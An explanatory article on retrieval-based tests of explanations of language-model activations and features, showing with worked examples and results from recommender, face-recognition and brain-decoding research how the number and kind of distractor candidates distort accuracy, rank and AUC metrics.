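# How the choice of candidates distorts retrieval-based evaluations of model explanations

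## What is a retrieval-based evaluation of an explanation?

A retrieval-based evaluation scores a written explanation of something inside an AI model. A reader uses the explanation to pick out the thing it describes from a set of candidates, only one of which is correct. Doing so more often than chance suggests that the explanation carries information about its subject. The format comes from information retrieval, the field behind search engines, in which a query should bring up the right documents from a large collection.

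The score depends on both the explanation and the wrong candidates. For example, the explanation "a text about law" is enough to identify a contract among recipes, but it doesn't help identify that contract among other contracts.

### Activations, features and the tools that explain them

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, an activation has 3,584 numbers. These numbers encode much of the information the model has extracted from the text up to that point, but a person can't tell what they represent by looking at them.

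One approach is to break activations into simpler parts. A feature is a single direction or unit in the model that is active on some inputs and not on others. Most individual neurons, though the obvious units to try, respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises a common explanation for this, which is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them.

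A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate an activation into features. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer vector that is almost entirely zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the nonzero entries. Each entry of the longer vector is a feature. The autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) have up to 262,000 features, of which usually a few dozen are active at once.

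Training does not name features, so naming them is a separate step. Paulo and colleagues show a language model 40 short texts on which a feature is active, with the activating tokens marked, and ask it to describe the pattern. One explanation is "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue."

A natural language autoencoder explains a whole activation at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two language models with the same architecture as the model under study:

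- The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes an explanation.
- The activation reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its state at the last token into a vector.

The pair does well when the rebuilt vector ĥ is close to the original activation h. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the mean activation and E denotes the average over many activations. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always returns the mean.

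Plain copies of the model do not work as a starting point, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the last activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4.

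Joint training then begins, without the summaries. The verbalizer writes explanations of an activation h, and an explanation gets a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor can reproduce h from it. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning to write explanations with higher rewards, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same explanations. A penalty for drifting from the earlier writing style helps keep the explanations in readable English, since the reconstruction goal alone would allow gibberish. The trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

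Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a very similar system, developed independently. The other main way to turn activations into text is to use an activation oracle. Researchers at Anthropic train this model on questions with known answers, such as what text came before a token or whether the sentiment is positive, and then use it to answer their own questions. They warn that its answers may be plausible guesses.

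### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Researchers can run any text through a model and record whether a feature is active, but this record doesn't show why. In 2024, EleutherAI, a research group, gave the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" fits every text on which the feature is active, but it also fits many on which it is not. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't". To tell these explanations from the correct one, a researcher has to test them on texts where the explanations make different predictions.

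Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general ground truth for what an activation encodes. Some claims in an explanation are about the input, such as "the user asks about trademarks". Anyone can check these against the text, and many turn out to be false. Claims about what the model believes or plans are more interesting, but the text often can't confirm or refute them. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats this as a case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when no outside observer can verify the answer.

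Researchers can get around this by setting up situations in which they know what the model should be representing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) does so with tasks such as identifying whether a hint has misled the model. But each situation takes work to build and covers one kind of content.

A retrieval test needs no such preparation. The researcher knows which activation went into the verbalizer, so they can check whether the text is matched to the right one, whatever the activation. But this tests only whether the text identifies the activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation falsely.

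### The parts of a test

Denamganaï describes these tests as referential games, after the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener has to use the message to pick the object. Here the message is the explanation, and the object is the source, which is the activation, feature or text that the explanation is about. The wrong candidates are distractors, and the source and K distractors form a candidate pool of N = K + 1 items.

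The listener may be a person, a language model, or a formula that compares vectors. It scores each candidate or picks one, and a metric combines the results of many tests into one number.

The verbalizer normally receives the source but none of the distractors, so it cannot choose details that set the source apart from them. Someone pointing out a person in a crowd, by contrast, can look at everyone else and mention the red hat that only that person is wearing. The verbalizer's explanation rules out a particular distractor only if the details it usually includes happen to cover the difference.

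### Picking the activation

In the most literal version, the candidates are activations. Chalnev took 1,000 of them, generated a description of each, turned each description back into a vector, and checked which of the 1,000 activations were nearest to it. The original activation was the nearest 95.7% of the time and among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. Random guessing would pick it 0.1% of the time. Chalnev thinks the result mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to text and back works, and provides little evidence about whether the descriptions are good.

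Denamganaï ran the same kind of test on a released natural language autoencoder, using one activation from each of 40 conversations, and measured 95.0% accuracy against a chance level of 2.5%. In both experiments, the listener was the network that had been trained on the speaker's texts, so the test did not require a person or outside model to understand them. Using this listener also means that large pools need little extra compute, because each added candidate requires only one more comparison of vectors.

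### Picking the explanation

The roles can also be reversed, so that the listener has the activation and chooses among explanations. Each of Denamganaï's lineups contains nine explanations: the verbalizer's own, which is assumed to be the true one, and eight distractors. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector, and the explanation's score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the activation (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way). When the distractors were explanations of activations from other conversations, the true explanation scored higher than every distractor in all 40 lineups, a total of 320 comparisons.

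*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses a lineup of five descriptions, with a language model as the listener. Its method splits a neuron's weights into several directions and describes each one. The listener sees a text that strongly activates the neuron, the description of the direction that best matches the text, and four descriptions from other neurons. It chose correctly in 49% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and layer, compared with 20% for guessing. With descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features, it chose correctly in 36% to 49% of cases. Large lineups are slow and expensive because the listener has to read every candidate, which is probably why lineups of this kind have fewer than ten.

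### Sorting texts: detection and fuzzing

For features, the candidates are usually texts, and many of them are correct answers. In a method called detection, the listener reads the explanation and judges whether the feature is active on each text. EleutherAI introduced detection as an alternative to simulation that requires less compute. In simulation, which is older, a language model predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

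EleutherAI's first version used 50 activating texts per feature, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random texts on which the feature was inactive. The listener, a language model, received them in shuffled groups of five. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 texts of each kind. Their median detection score was about 0.75, and random explanations scored 0.51.

In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the listener must say whether the marks are in the right places. EleutherAI took 70 activating texts per feature. It marked the activating tokens in 50 of them and other tokens in the remaining 20, matching the average number of marks in the first 50. Neuronpedia, a public website of model features, stores smaller tests. Those that Chen (2026) examined in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* have 20 activating texts, each 17 tokens long, and five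 non-activating texts.

Detection and fuzzing scores can differ sharply. Paulo and colleagues report a feature whose explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of 0.43. In fuzzing, the listener could identify a marked "is needed" as the right sort of verb. Detection has no marks, and nearly any sentence contains such a verb, so the listener had little basis for choosing between sentences.

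These tests often have unequal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, which makes plain accuracy misleading. With 50 activating texts and 20 others, a listener that always answers "yes" is right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating texts that got a "yes" and the share of non-activating texts that got a "no", so the same listener gets 50%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports detection as an AUC (defined below), so "detection scores" from two papers can be different quantities.

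Paulo and colleagues also have a version that works like a search engine. The explanation is the query, and a small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, ranks the texts by their similarity to it. This takes very little compute, but the scores agree less well with human ratings of explanations than fuzzing scores do, with a rank correlation of 0.32 against 0.69.

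### Finding the odd text out

A low detection score has at least two possible causes. The explanation may be bad, or the feature may have no pattern that anyone could put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these causes by leaving the explanation out. In intruder detection, the listener sees five texts of 32 tokens each and has to find the intruder, the only one that does not activate the feature. The activating tokens in the other four are marked, and so are some random tokens in the intruder, because a text without marks would be easy to spot. The intruder comes from texts that activate other features. Paulo and Belrose adapted the task from a 2009 test of topic models by Chang and colleagues, in which people look for the word that does not belong.

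Random guessing would score 20% on this task. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 105 features and averaged 64%, or 78% on the texts with the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. If a feature scores well on this task but badly on detection, it probably has a pattern that its explanation misses.

### The metrics, on one small pool

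Suppose a pool holds five activations, A to E, and a listener scores all five against explanations of A, B and C in turn. The scores are invented, and the score for the activation being explained is in bold.

| Source | A | B | C | D | E | Rank of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.74** | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 2 |
| B | 0.40 | **0.90** | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 1 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.71 | **0.52** | 0.49 | 0.60 | 4 |

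The common metrics summarise these three tests as follows.

| Metric | Definition | Value here | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Share of tests in which the source ranks first | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Recall at 2 | Share of tests in which the source is in the top two | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Mean rank | Average rank of the source (lower is better) | (2 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.33 | 3 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Average of 1/rank | (1/2 + 1 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58 | 0.46 |
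| Lineup AUC | Share of distractors that the source outscores, averaged over tests | (3/4 + 4/4 + 1/4)/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |

Recall at k works the same way for any k. When a pool has several right answers, recall at k is the share of them that reach the top k. Mean reciprocal rank is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. A move from second place to first adds 0.5 to a test's value, while a move from fifth to fourth adds 0.05. Mean rank counts both moves equally, and so does the lineup AUC, which is a rescaled rank: (N − r)/(N − 1) for a source at rank r in a pool of N.

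AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of right candidates a listener accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts, as the score needed for acceptance is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a random right candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. In a detection test, the AUC therefore compares every activating text with every non-activating one.

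The AUC depends on whether each source is compared only with distractors from its own test. If all three sources above are compared with all twelve distractor scores, the sources win 28 of 36 comparisons and the AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.78, largely because the high scores in the first two rows beat distractors from other rows. Denamganaï uses the within-test version and states its limit, which is that it shows only whether a listener can rank the candidates of one conversation. The pooled version shows whether a single fixed threshold would work for all conversations.

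### Another kind of pool

A candidate pool, the set that the listener has to rank, is different from a judgment pool in information retrieval. A test collection may hold millions of documents, and nobody can read all of them for every query, so the organisers merge the top results of several search systems and have people judge only those. This merged set is the judgment pool. It is used to decide which documents count as relevant, and the systems still search the whole collection.

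Tests of explanations often use a pool of candidates without checking which of them the explanation is true of. The source counts as correct because the explanation came from it, and every other candidate counts as wrong. If the explanation is also true of a distractor, a listener that picks that distractor is still marked wrong.

### What the designer decides

The designer of such a test must choose how many distractors to use. The experiments above use between four and 999, so chance top-1 accuracy ranges from 20% to 0.1%. The number often depends on the listener, because comparing vectors takes far less time than reading texts.

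The designer must also choose a source for the distractors. In detection, they are usually random texts from a corpus, and in intruder detection, they are texts that activate some other feature. In a lineup, they are explanations of other activations or other neurons, or false explanations that the designer has a model write.

How much the distractors resemble the source is closely tied to where they come from. Random texts are weak distractors because they rarely contain the word "stop", and a text without it cannot reveal that an explanation left out the "don't". EleutherAI and later Paulo and colleagues suggested taking counterexamples from features whose directions are close to that of the feature being tested.

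The last decision is how to check that the distractors are wrong. For a feature and a text this is easy, since running the model on the text shows whether the feature is active. When the distractors are explanations, a judge has to decide whether each one is wrong. Denamganaï had a language model rewrite true explanations so that a single claim became false. A second check, also by a language model, confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of the rewrites. Some of the rejected rewrites had just swapped a word for a near-synonym, such as "benefits" for "advantages".

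## How does the score change with the number of candidates?

Adding random distractors to a pool lowers top-1 accuracy, because each new candidate may outscore the source. How fast accuracy falls depends on how the listener's mistakes are spread across the explanations. Accuracy hardly changes as the pool grows if a few useless explanations cause nearly all the mistakes, but it falls sharply if every explanation is slightly vague.

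### The formula

If the listener scored every possible candidate against one explanation, a share u of them would score higher than the source. For example, u = 0.01 means that one candidate in a hundred outscores the source.

A single random distractor scores lower than the source with probability 1 − u. The source ranks first only if all K distractors score lower, and since the draws are independent, this has probability (1 − u)^K. Different explanations have different values of u, so the expected top-1 accuracy is an average over explanations:

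A(K) = E[(1 − u)^K]

*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) proves the same result for classifiers that choose among k classes. Their accuracy is the (k − 1)th moment of the distribution of 1 − u, which is the average of (1 − u)^(k − 1).

The formula holds only if the distractors are a random sample of the population and the listener's score for one candidate does not depend on which others are in the pool. A listener that compares vectors meets the second condition, but a language model that reads five descriptions in one prompt may not, because each description can affect how it judges the others.

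With one distractor, the formula gives A(1) = 1 − ū, where ū is the average of u. This pairwise score is also the expected lineup AUC at every pool size. The expected AUC therefore depends only on the average of u, while top-1 accuracy in a larger pool depends on the whole distribution of u.

The table shows three invented sets of explanations with the same pairwise score. In the first, every explanation has u = 0.025. In the second, 5% of the explanations are useless (u = 0.5) and the rest are perfect (u = 0). In the third, every explanation fits 5% of the population equally well, and the listener picks at random among the candidates that fit.

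| Distractors (K) | All have u = 0.025 | 5% useless, 95% perfect | All fit 5% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 39 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 99 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 999 | practically 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

In a pool of 1,000 candidates, about 50 fit the explanation, so the listener picks the right one about one time in 50.

The first column is the worst case for this pairwise score. Because (1 − u)^K is a convex function of u, variation in u between explanations can only raise top-1 accuracy for a fixed average u. The best case is 0.975 at every pool size, when every candidate outscores the source for 2.5% of the explanations and none does for the rest. A pairwise score of 0.975 is therefore compatible with any top-1 accuracy from 0.37 to 0.975 among 40 candidates.

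A small pool also can't reveal small values of u. If u = 0.001, the source ranks first 96% of the time against 39 distractors but only 37% against 999. As a rough guide, a test with K distractors can detect u when it is about 1/K or larger.

### Comparing 95.7% among 1,000 with 95.0% among 40

Chalnev's headline score for picking the right activation is 95.7% among 1,000 candidates, and Denamganaï's is 95.0% among 40. The scores are similar, but Chalnev's test had about 26 times as many distractors.

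One way to put the two tests on the same scale is to assume that each distractor outscores the source with the same probability e, independently and for every explanation. With K distractors, accuracy is then (1 − e)^K, so e = 1 − accuracy^(1/K). This gives an e of about 0.000044 for Chalnev's test and 0.0013 for Denamganaï's, so Chalnev's system seems to make about a thirtieth as many errors per distractor.

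This assumption fails because explanations differ in quality. If one distractor outscores the source, the explanation is more likely to be bad, so other distractors are more likely to outscore the source too. Errors therefore cluster in a few tests, and a failed test counts as one error however many distractors outscore the source. As a result, e is never higher than the true average of u, and for the same explanations it stays the same or shrinks as the pool grows.

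In the second column of the table, accuracy is 95% with both 39 and 999 distractors, so e is 0.0013 in the smaller pool and 0.000051 in the larger one. These values differ by a factor of 26, even though both tests use the same explanations, whose true average u is 0.025. Pool size alone could therefore account for nearly all of the thirtyfold gap between the published figures.

The assumption gives forecasts that are too low for larger pools. From an accuracy of 95.0% among 40 candidates, it gives 27% among 1,000. If the 95.0% is exact, 27% is the lowest accuracy the formula allows among 1,000 candidates, and the highest is 95.0%.

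It is safer to go in the other direction, from a larger pool to a smaller one. Zheng and colleagues point out that the ranks from a large test are enough to calculate the average accuracy over all smaller pools drawn from it. A source that ranked second among 1,000 will rank first in a random pool of 40 unless the pool includes the one candidate above it, so it succeeds 96% of the time. A source that ranked fifth succeeds only if the pool excludes all four candidates above it, which happens 85% of the time.

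Chalnev's top-five accuracy of 99.1% lets us estimate accuracy in smaller pools. Of the 1,000 sources, 957 ranked first, 34 ranked second to fifth, and 9 ranked lower. In pools of 40, average accuracy would be between 98.6% and 99.7%, depending on the exact ranks.

At the same pool size, then, the failure rates are 0.3–1.4% and 5%. The 5% is two failures in 40 tests, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 83% to 99%. In a second experiment, with 60 conversations, Denamganaï measured 91.7% accuracy. The models and texts also differ from Chalnev's, so these numbers don't justify ranking the two systems.

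The pairwise results don't help much here. In Denamganaï's lineups of nine explanations, the true one won all 320 comparisons, which sounds better than 95.0%. But if e were 0.0013, the expected number of losses in 320 comparisons would be only 0.4, so a perfect record would not be surprising. (The candidates there were explanations instead of activations, so the two error rates need not be equal anyway.)

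### Measured curves

Researchers who identify images from brain scans, or people from photographs, have measured accuracy with several numbers of candidates. Their tests have the same structure as a retrieval test of explanations, in that each uses a noisy description to pick out the item it describes from a set of candidates.

In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) scanned two people's brains while they viewed 1,750 photographs, and fitted a model to predict how each small region of the visual cortex responds to any image. They then showed them 120 new photographs. For each one, they predicted the brain activity that every candidate image would cause and chose the candidate whose prediction correlated best with the measured activity. For one of the two people, accuracy fell from 92% with 100 candidates to 82% with 1,000.

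*Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* (2017) reports a later experiment in which accuracy started much lower, falling from about 38% among 45 images to 29% among 200.

Face recognition has been tested with the widest range of pool sizes. In 2015, the best algorithms were close to perfect on the leading benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was equivalent to a test with about ten distractors. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) collected a million photographs of strangers from Flickr and tested the same algorithms with 10 to 1,000,000 distractors. Algorithms that scored above 95% with ten distractors scored between 35% and 75% with a million. Two simple baseline methods, which had done reasonably well on the small benchmark, fell below 10%. All these algorithms are now long out of date.

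The next table compares these results with what the equal-error assumption predicts from the smaller pool.

| Test | Smaller pool | Larger pool, measured | Larger pool, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, first person | 92% among 100 | 82% among 1,000 | 43% |
| Population receptive field model | 38% among 45 | 29% among 200 | 1% |
| Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues, better algorithms | above 95% with 10 distractors | 35–75% with 1,000,000 distractors | practically 0% |

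Accuracy always fell by much less than the assumption predicts, which suggests that u varied a lot between items. Kay and colleagues found that errors tended to occur when the chosen image resembled the correct one. An image with many lookalikes has a high u and probably already fails in the small pool.

The small face-recognition test was a poor predictor of how far each algorithm's accuracy would fall. Among algorithms that all scored above 95% on it, some were twice as accurate as others when the candidates included a million strangers.

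Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues also measured verification, in which an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person. The results were similar with 10,000 and with a million distractors. We would expect this from the formula, because verification considers one pair at a time. If a face wrongly matches 1% of 10,000 distractors, it will wrongly match about 1% of a million, even though the number of wrong matches grows from 100 to about 10,000.

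### Predicting a large pool from a small one

To allow for differences between explanations, which the equal-error assumption ignores, we can estimate u separately for each one. The simplest estimate is the share of test distractors that outscored the source. The forecast for a larger pool is then the average of (1 − estimated u)^K across explanations.

This errs in the opposite direction. Suppose an explanation has u = 0.01 and the test has 39 distractors. The source ranks above all of them 68% of the time. The estimate of u is then zero, so the forecast probability of ranking first is 100% for a pool of any size. The average forecast for 999 distractors is therefore about 68%, but the true probability is 0.004%.

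Kay and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each brain scan with 999 library images and replacing the 999 correlations with a smooth curve. The curve extends a little beyond the highest correlation, so even an image that correlated with the scan more strongly than all 999 has a small chance of losing to the next candidate. They reported that their forecasts were accurate when checked against measured accuracy among six million images. For the first participant, they predicted an accuracy above 10% for sets of up to about 200 billion (10^11.3) images, but nobody has tested sets that large.

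Zheng and colleagues object that such forecasts depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. Too little smoothing makes the forecasts too high. They also note that raising even an unbiased estimate of a probability to a large power gives a biased result. Their own method calculates the average accuracy for every pool size up to the one measured, then looks for a distribution of u that fits all of these accuracies at once.

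In simulations, at the noise level where their method did worst, its root-mean-square error was 3.2 percentage points when going from 500 classes to 1,000 and 9.8 points when going from 500 to 10,000. Starting from 5,000 classes, the errors were 0.9 points for a doubling and 5.4 points for a twentyfold increase, so a larger starting pool helps even if the ratio between the pools stays the same. Two versions of the smoothing method did better from 500 to 10,000, with errors of 7.6 and 4.5 points.

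Scores contain information that ranks leave out. A source that barely beat the best of 39 distractors is more likely to lose in a bigger pool than one that won by a wide margin, though both ranked first. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from observed accuracies and the distribution of scores. It reports much better predictions than earlier methods on object detection, face recognition and brain decoding.

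If only published accuracies are available, we have to assume a shape for the curve. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) derives a shape from the case in which several people share the same known details, such as postcode and date of birth. If four people in a collection share them, the chance of picking the right person is 1/4, as with the vague explanations in the third column of the first table. The resulting curve has two parameters, which measure the average amount of identifying information and how heavy the tail of its distribution is.

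They fitted this curve to accuracies measured in small collections and compared its forecasts with the accuracy in the full collection. They tested exact matching on fixed details, sparse matching on a few points from a long record (such as four places someone visited), and robust matching, in which a trained model compares noisy data such as faces or writing. Robust matching is the closest of the three to comparing activations. The table gives the typical forecast errors in percentage points, with the error of a random guess for comparison.

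| Largest measured collection, as a share of the full one | Exact | Sparse | Robust | Random guess (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 19.1 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.6 | 13.4 | 21.6 |
| 1% | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| 0.1% | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 | 28.7 |

A pool of 40 activations is 4% of a pool of 1,000. If explanations behave like the data in the robust tests, a forecast of the score at 1,000 from the score at 40 would typically be off by 13 points or a little more. A forecast from 40 to 40,000 would be only slightly better than a guess.

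Rocher and colleagues also compare Google's FaceNet, one of the face-recognition systems in the 2015 benchmark, with a method that identifies authors by their writing style. The two are roughly equally accurate among 100 people, but the accuracy of the authorship method drops quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. FaceNet still identified about 70% of the celebrities among a million strangers, and its accuracy among the world's 7.53 billion people would be 62% according to the fitted curve.

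## Can the sample of distractors change which method wins?

Two methods can swap places when the number of distractors changes, even if researchers average over unlimited repetitions of the test. Suppose that all of one method's explanations have u = 0.01, meaning that one candidate in a hundred outscores the source. Another method produces useless explanations (u = 0.5) 5% of the time and perfect ones (u = 0) the rest of the time. With four random distractors, top-1 accuracy is 96.1% for the first method and 95.3% for the second. With eight, it is 92.3% and 95.0%, so the second method wins. Avrahamy and colleagues used four distractors in their lineups, and Denamganaï used eight.

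Much of the research on this problem concerns recommender systems, which rank a catalogue of items, such as films, for each user. To test one, researchers hide an item that the user chose and check how high the system ranks it. The hidden item corresponds to the source, the user's history to the explanation, and the other items to the distractors. Catalogues can be very large, so many researchers rank the hidden item against only about 100 other items chosen at random.

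### How a small sample changes a metric

Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, compare the source's true rank r among all n items with its rank r̃ in a sample that holds the source and m random distractors. Each distractor outranks the source with probability u = (r − 1)/(n − 1), so

r̃ = 1 + Binomial(m, (r − 1)/(n − 1))

where the binomial variable counts the distractors that outrank the source. The expected score in the sample is the metric's average over this distribution, which can be very different from its value at the true rank.

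*Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) derives an expected reciprocal rank of (1 − (1 − u)^(m+1)) / ((m + 1)u). The table applies this formula to a catalogue of 10,000 items.

| True rank of the source | Exact reciprocal rank | Expected value with 99 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

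In the full ranking, a source in 2nd place scores 50 times as much as one in 100th place. When each is ranked against a sample of 99 distractors, it scores only 1.6 times as much. The sample almost never includes the one item above the 2nd-place source, so that source nearly always comes first. The 100th-place source also comes first 37% of the time, because the sample misses all 99 items above it.

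With a single distractor, every metric that scores first place above second puts methods in the same order as AUC. The sampled rank can only be 1 or 2, so the expected score of any metric M is M(2) + (1 − u)(M(1) − M(2)), which is linear in u. A method's average score therefore depends only on its average u, as AUC does. As the sample grows, each metric gradually approaches its exact form.

Krichene and Rendle call a metric consistent under sampling if the expected sampled scores always put two methods in the same order as the exact scores. AUC is consistent, unlike recall at k, average precision and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives a single source at rank r a score of 1/log₂(r + 1).

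### Three recommenders and 10,000 items

Krichene and Rendle illustrate this with three invented recommenders, each tested five times on a catalogue of 10,000 items. Every test has one right answer, so average precision is the same as mean reciprocal rank. The sampled scores use 99 distractors and are averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

| Recommender | True ranks in the five tests | Average precision, exact | Average precision, sampled | Recall at 10, exact | Recall at 10, sampled | AUC |
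|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.990 |
| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.555 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.843 |

C has the lowest sampled average precision, even though its one second-place ranking gives it ten times the exact average precision of A or B. A and B tie on exact average precision, but A's sampled average precision is almost twice B's.

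The ranking of the methods also depends on the sample size. By average precision, they rank A, C, B with fewer than 50 distractors, A, B, C with about 200, and C, A, B with about 500. For recall at 10, Rendle finds that reliable results require about 5,000 distractors, which is half the catalogue.

Sampled recall is easier to interpret than sampled average precision, because it approximates exact recall at a larger cut-off. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the relation between the two cut-offs as roughly linear, so the top 10 of 100 candidates corresponds to about the top 1,000 of 10,000 items. Exact recall at 1,000 is 1.0 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, close to the sampled values in the table.

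The same example works for explanations. Suppose methods A, B and C each explain five features from a sparse autoencoder's full dictionary of 10,000, and a listener scores how well every feature in the dictionary fits each explanation. A's explanations are all vague, and 99 other features fit each one better than the feature it was written for. One of C's explanations almost singles out its feature, but the other four are worse than any of A's. Someone who reads the ten best matches for each explanation will find the right feature once in five tries with C and never with A or B. But if a researcher draws 99 random features as distractors, A wins on every metric.

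A is the best method for narrowing the dictionary down to a few hundred features, and it has the highest exact AUC. Reporting a metric designed for the top of the list is a mistake when the pool is too small to measure anything there.

Changing the sample size can reverse which method has the higher expected score only if each method is better in a different part of the ranking. If one method places at least as many sources as the other in the top 1, the top 2 and so on down the list, its expected score is at least as high for every sample size. This holds for any metric that never gives a worse rank a higher score.

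### Reversals with real recommenders

Krichene and Rendle also tested real recommenders on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Sampled recall, average precision and NDCG all ranked the worst recommender first. The sampled scores varied little between repetitions, so the wrong ranking came from bias rather than noise.

Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, trained four neural recommenders on five datasets. They ranked each hidden item against the whole catalogue, against 100 items drawn uniformly, and against 100 drawn in proportion to their popularity. The table shows recall at 10 on the smaller of their two MovieLens datasets, which has 3,416 films.

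| Recommender | Whole catalogue | 100 distractors, by popularity | 100 distractors, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.224 | 0.628 | 0.768 |
| NARM | 0.202 | 0.628 | 0.764 |
| SASRec | 0.185 | 0.656 | 0.798 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.160 | 0.663 | 0.763 |

BERT4Rec goes from last place to first when the distractors are popular films. Its developers used this kind of sampling when they reported that it beat earlier systems.

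Neither uniform nor popularity sampling reproduced the full ranking on any of the five datasets. Dallmann and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of recommender pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was between 0 and 0.67 for uniform sampling and between −0.67 and 0.67 for popularity sampling. Larger samples helped on some datasets, but on one with 54,542 products, the order was still changing when the sample included almost half of them, and the researchers could not identify a safe sample size.

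Even large leads can reverse. Hidasi and Czapp (2023, *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*) compared pairs of recommenders on data from online shops. On one dataset, a lead of 8.1% in recall at 20 became a deficit of 4.7% with 100 distractors. On another, a lead of 49.5% in recall at 1 became a deficit of 1.6%. They calculate that an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 has a more than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 against 100 random distractors.

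### Correcting the sampled rank

The simplest correction scales the sampled rank up to the full catalogue before applying the metric:

r̂ = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m

On average, r̂ equals the true rank. In their MovieLens test, Krichene and Rendle found that this correction identified the better of two recommenders more often than the raw sampled metrics did. (Four years after the full version of their paper, Subbiah, Rendle and Aggarwal (2024), in *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling*, used the same formula to train recommenders, and it helped most with small samples.)

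However, an unbiased rank estimate does not give an unbiased score. With 99 distractors and 10,000 items, the estimated rank can only be 1, 102, 203 and so on. A source at true rank 100 gets an estimate of 1 in 37% of samples, which makes its reciprocal rank 1 instead of 0.01. In the example with three recommenders, the corrected average precisions are about 0.378, 0.273 and 0.224, so C still comes last. The correction also adds noise, raising the standard deviation of A's score over five tests from 0.13 to 0.21.

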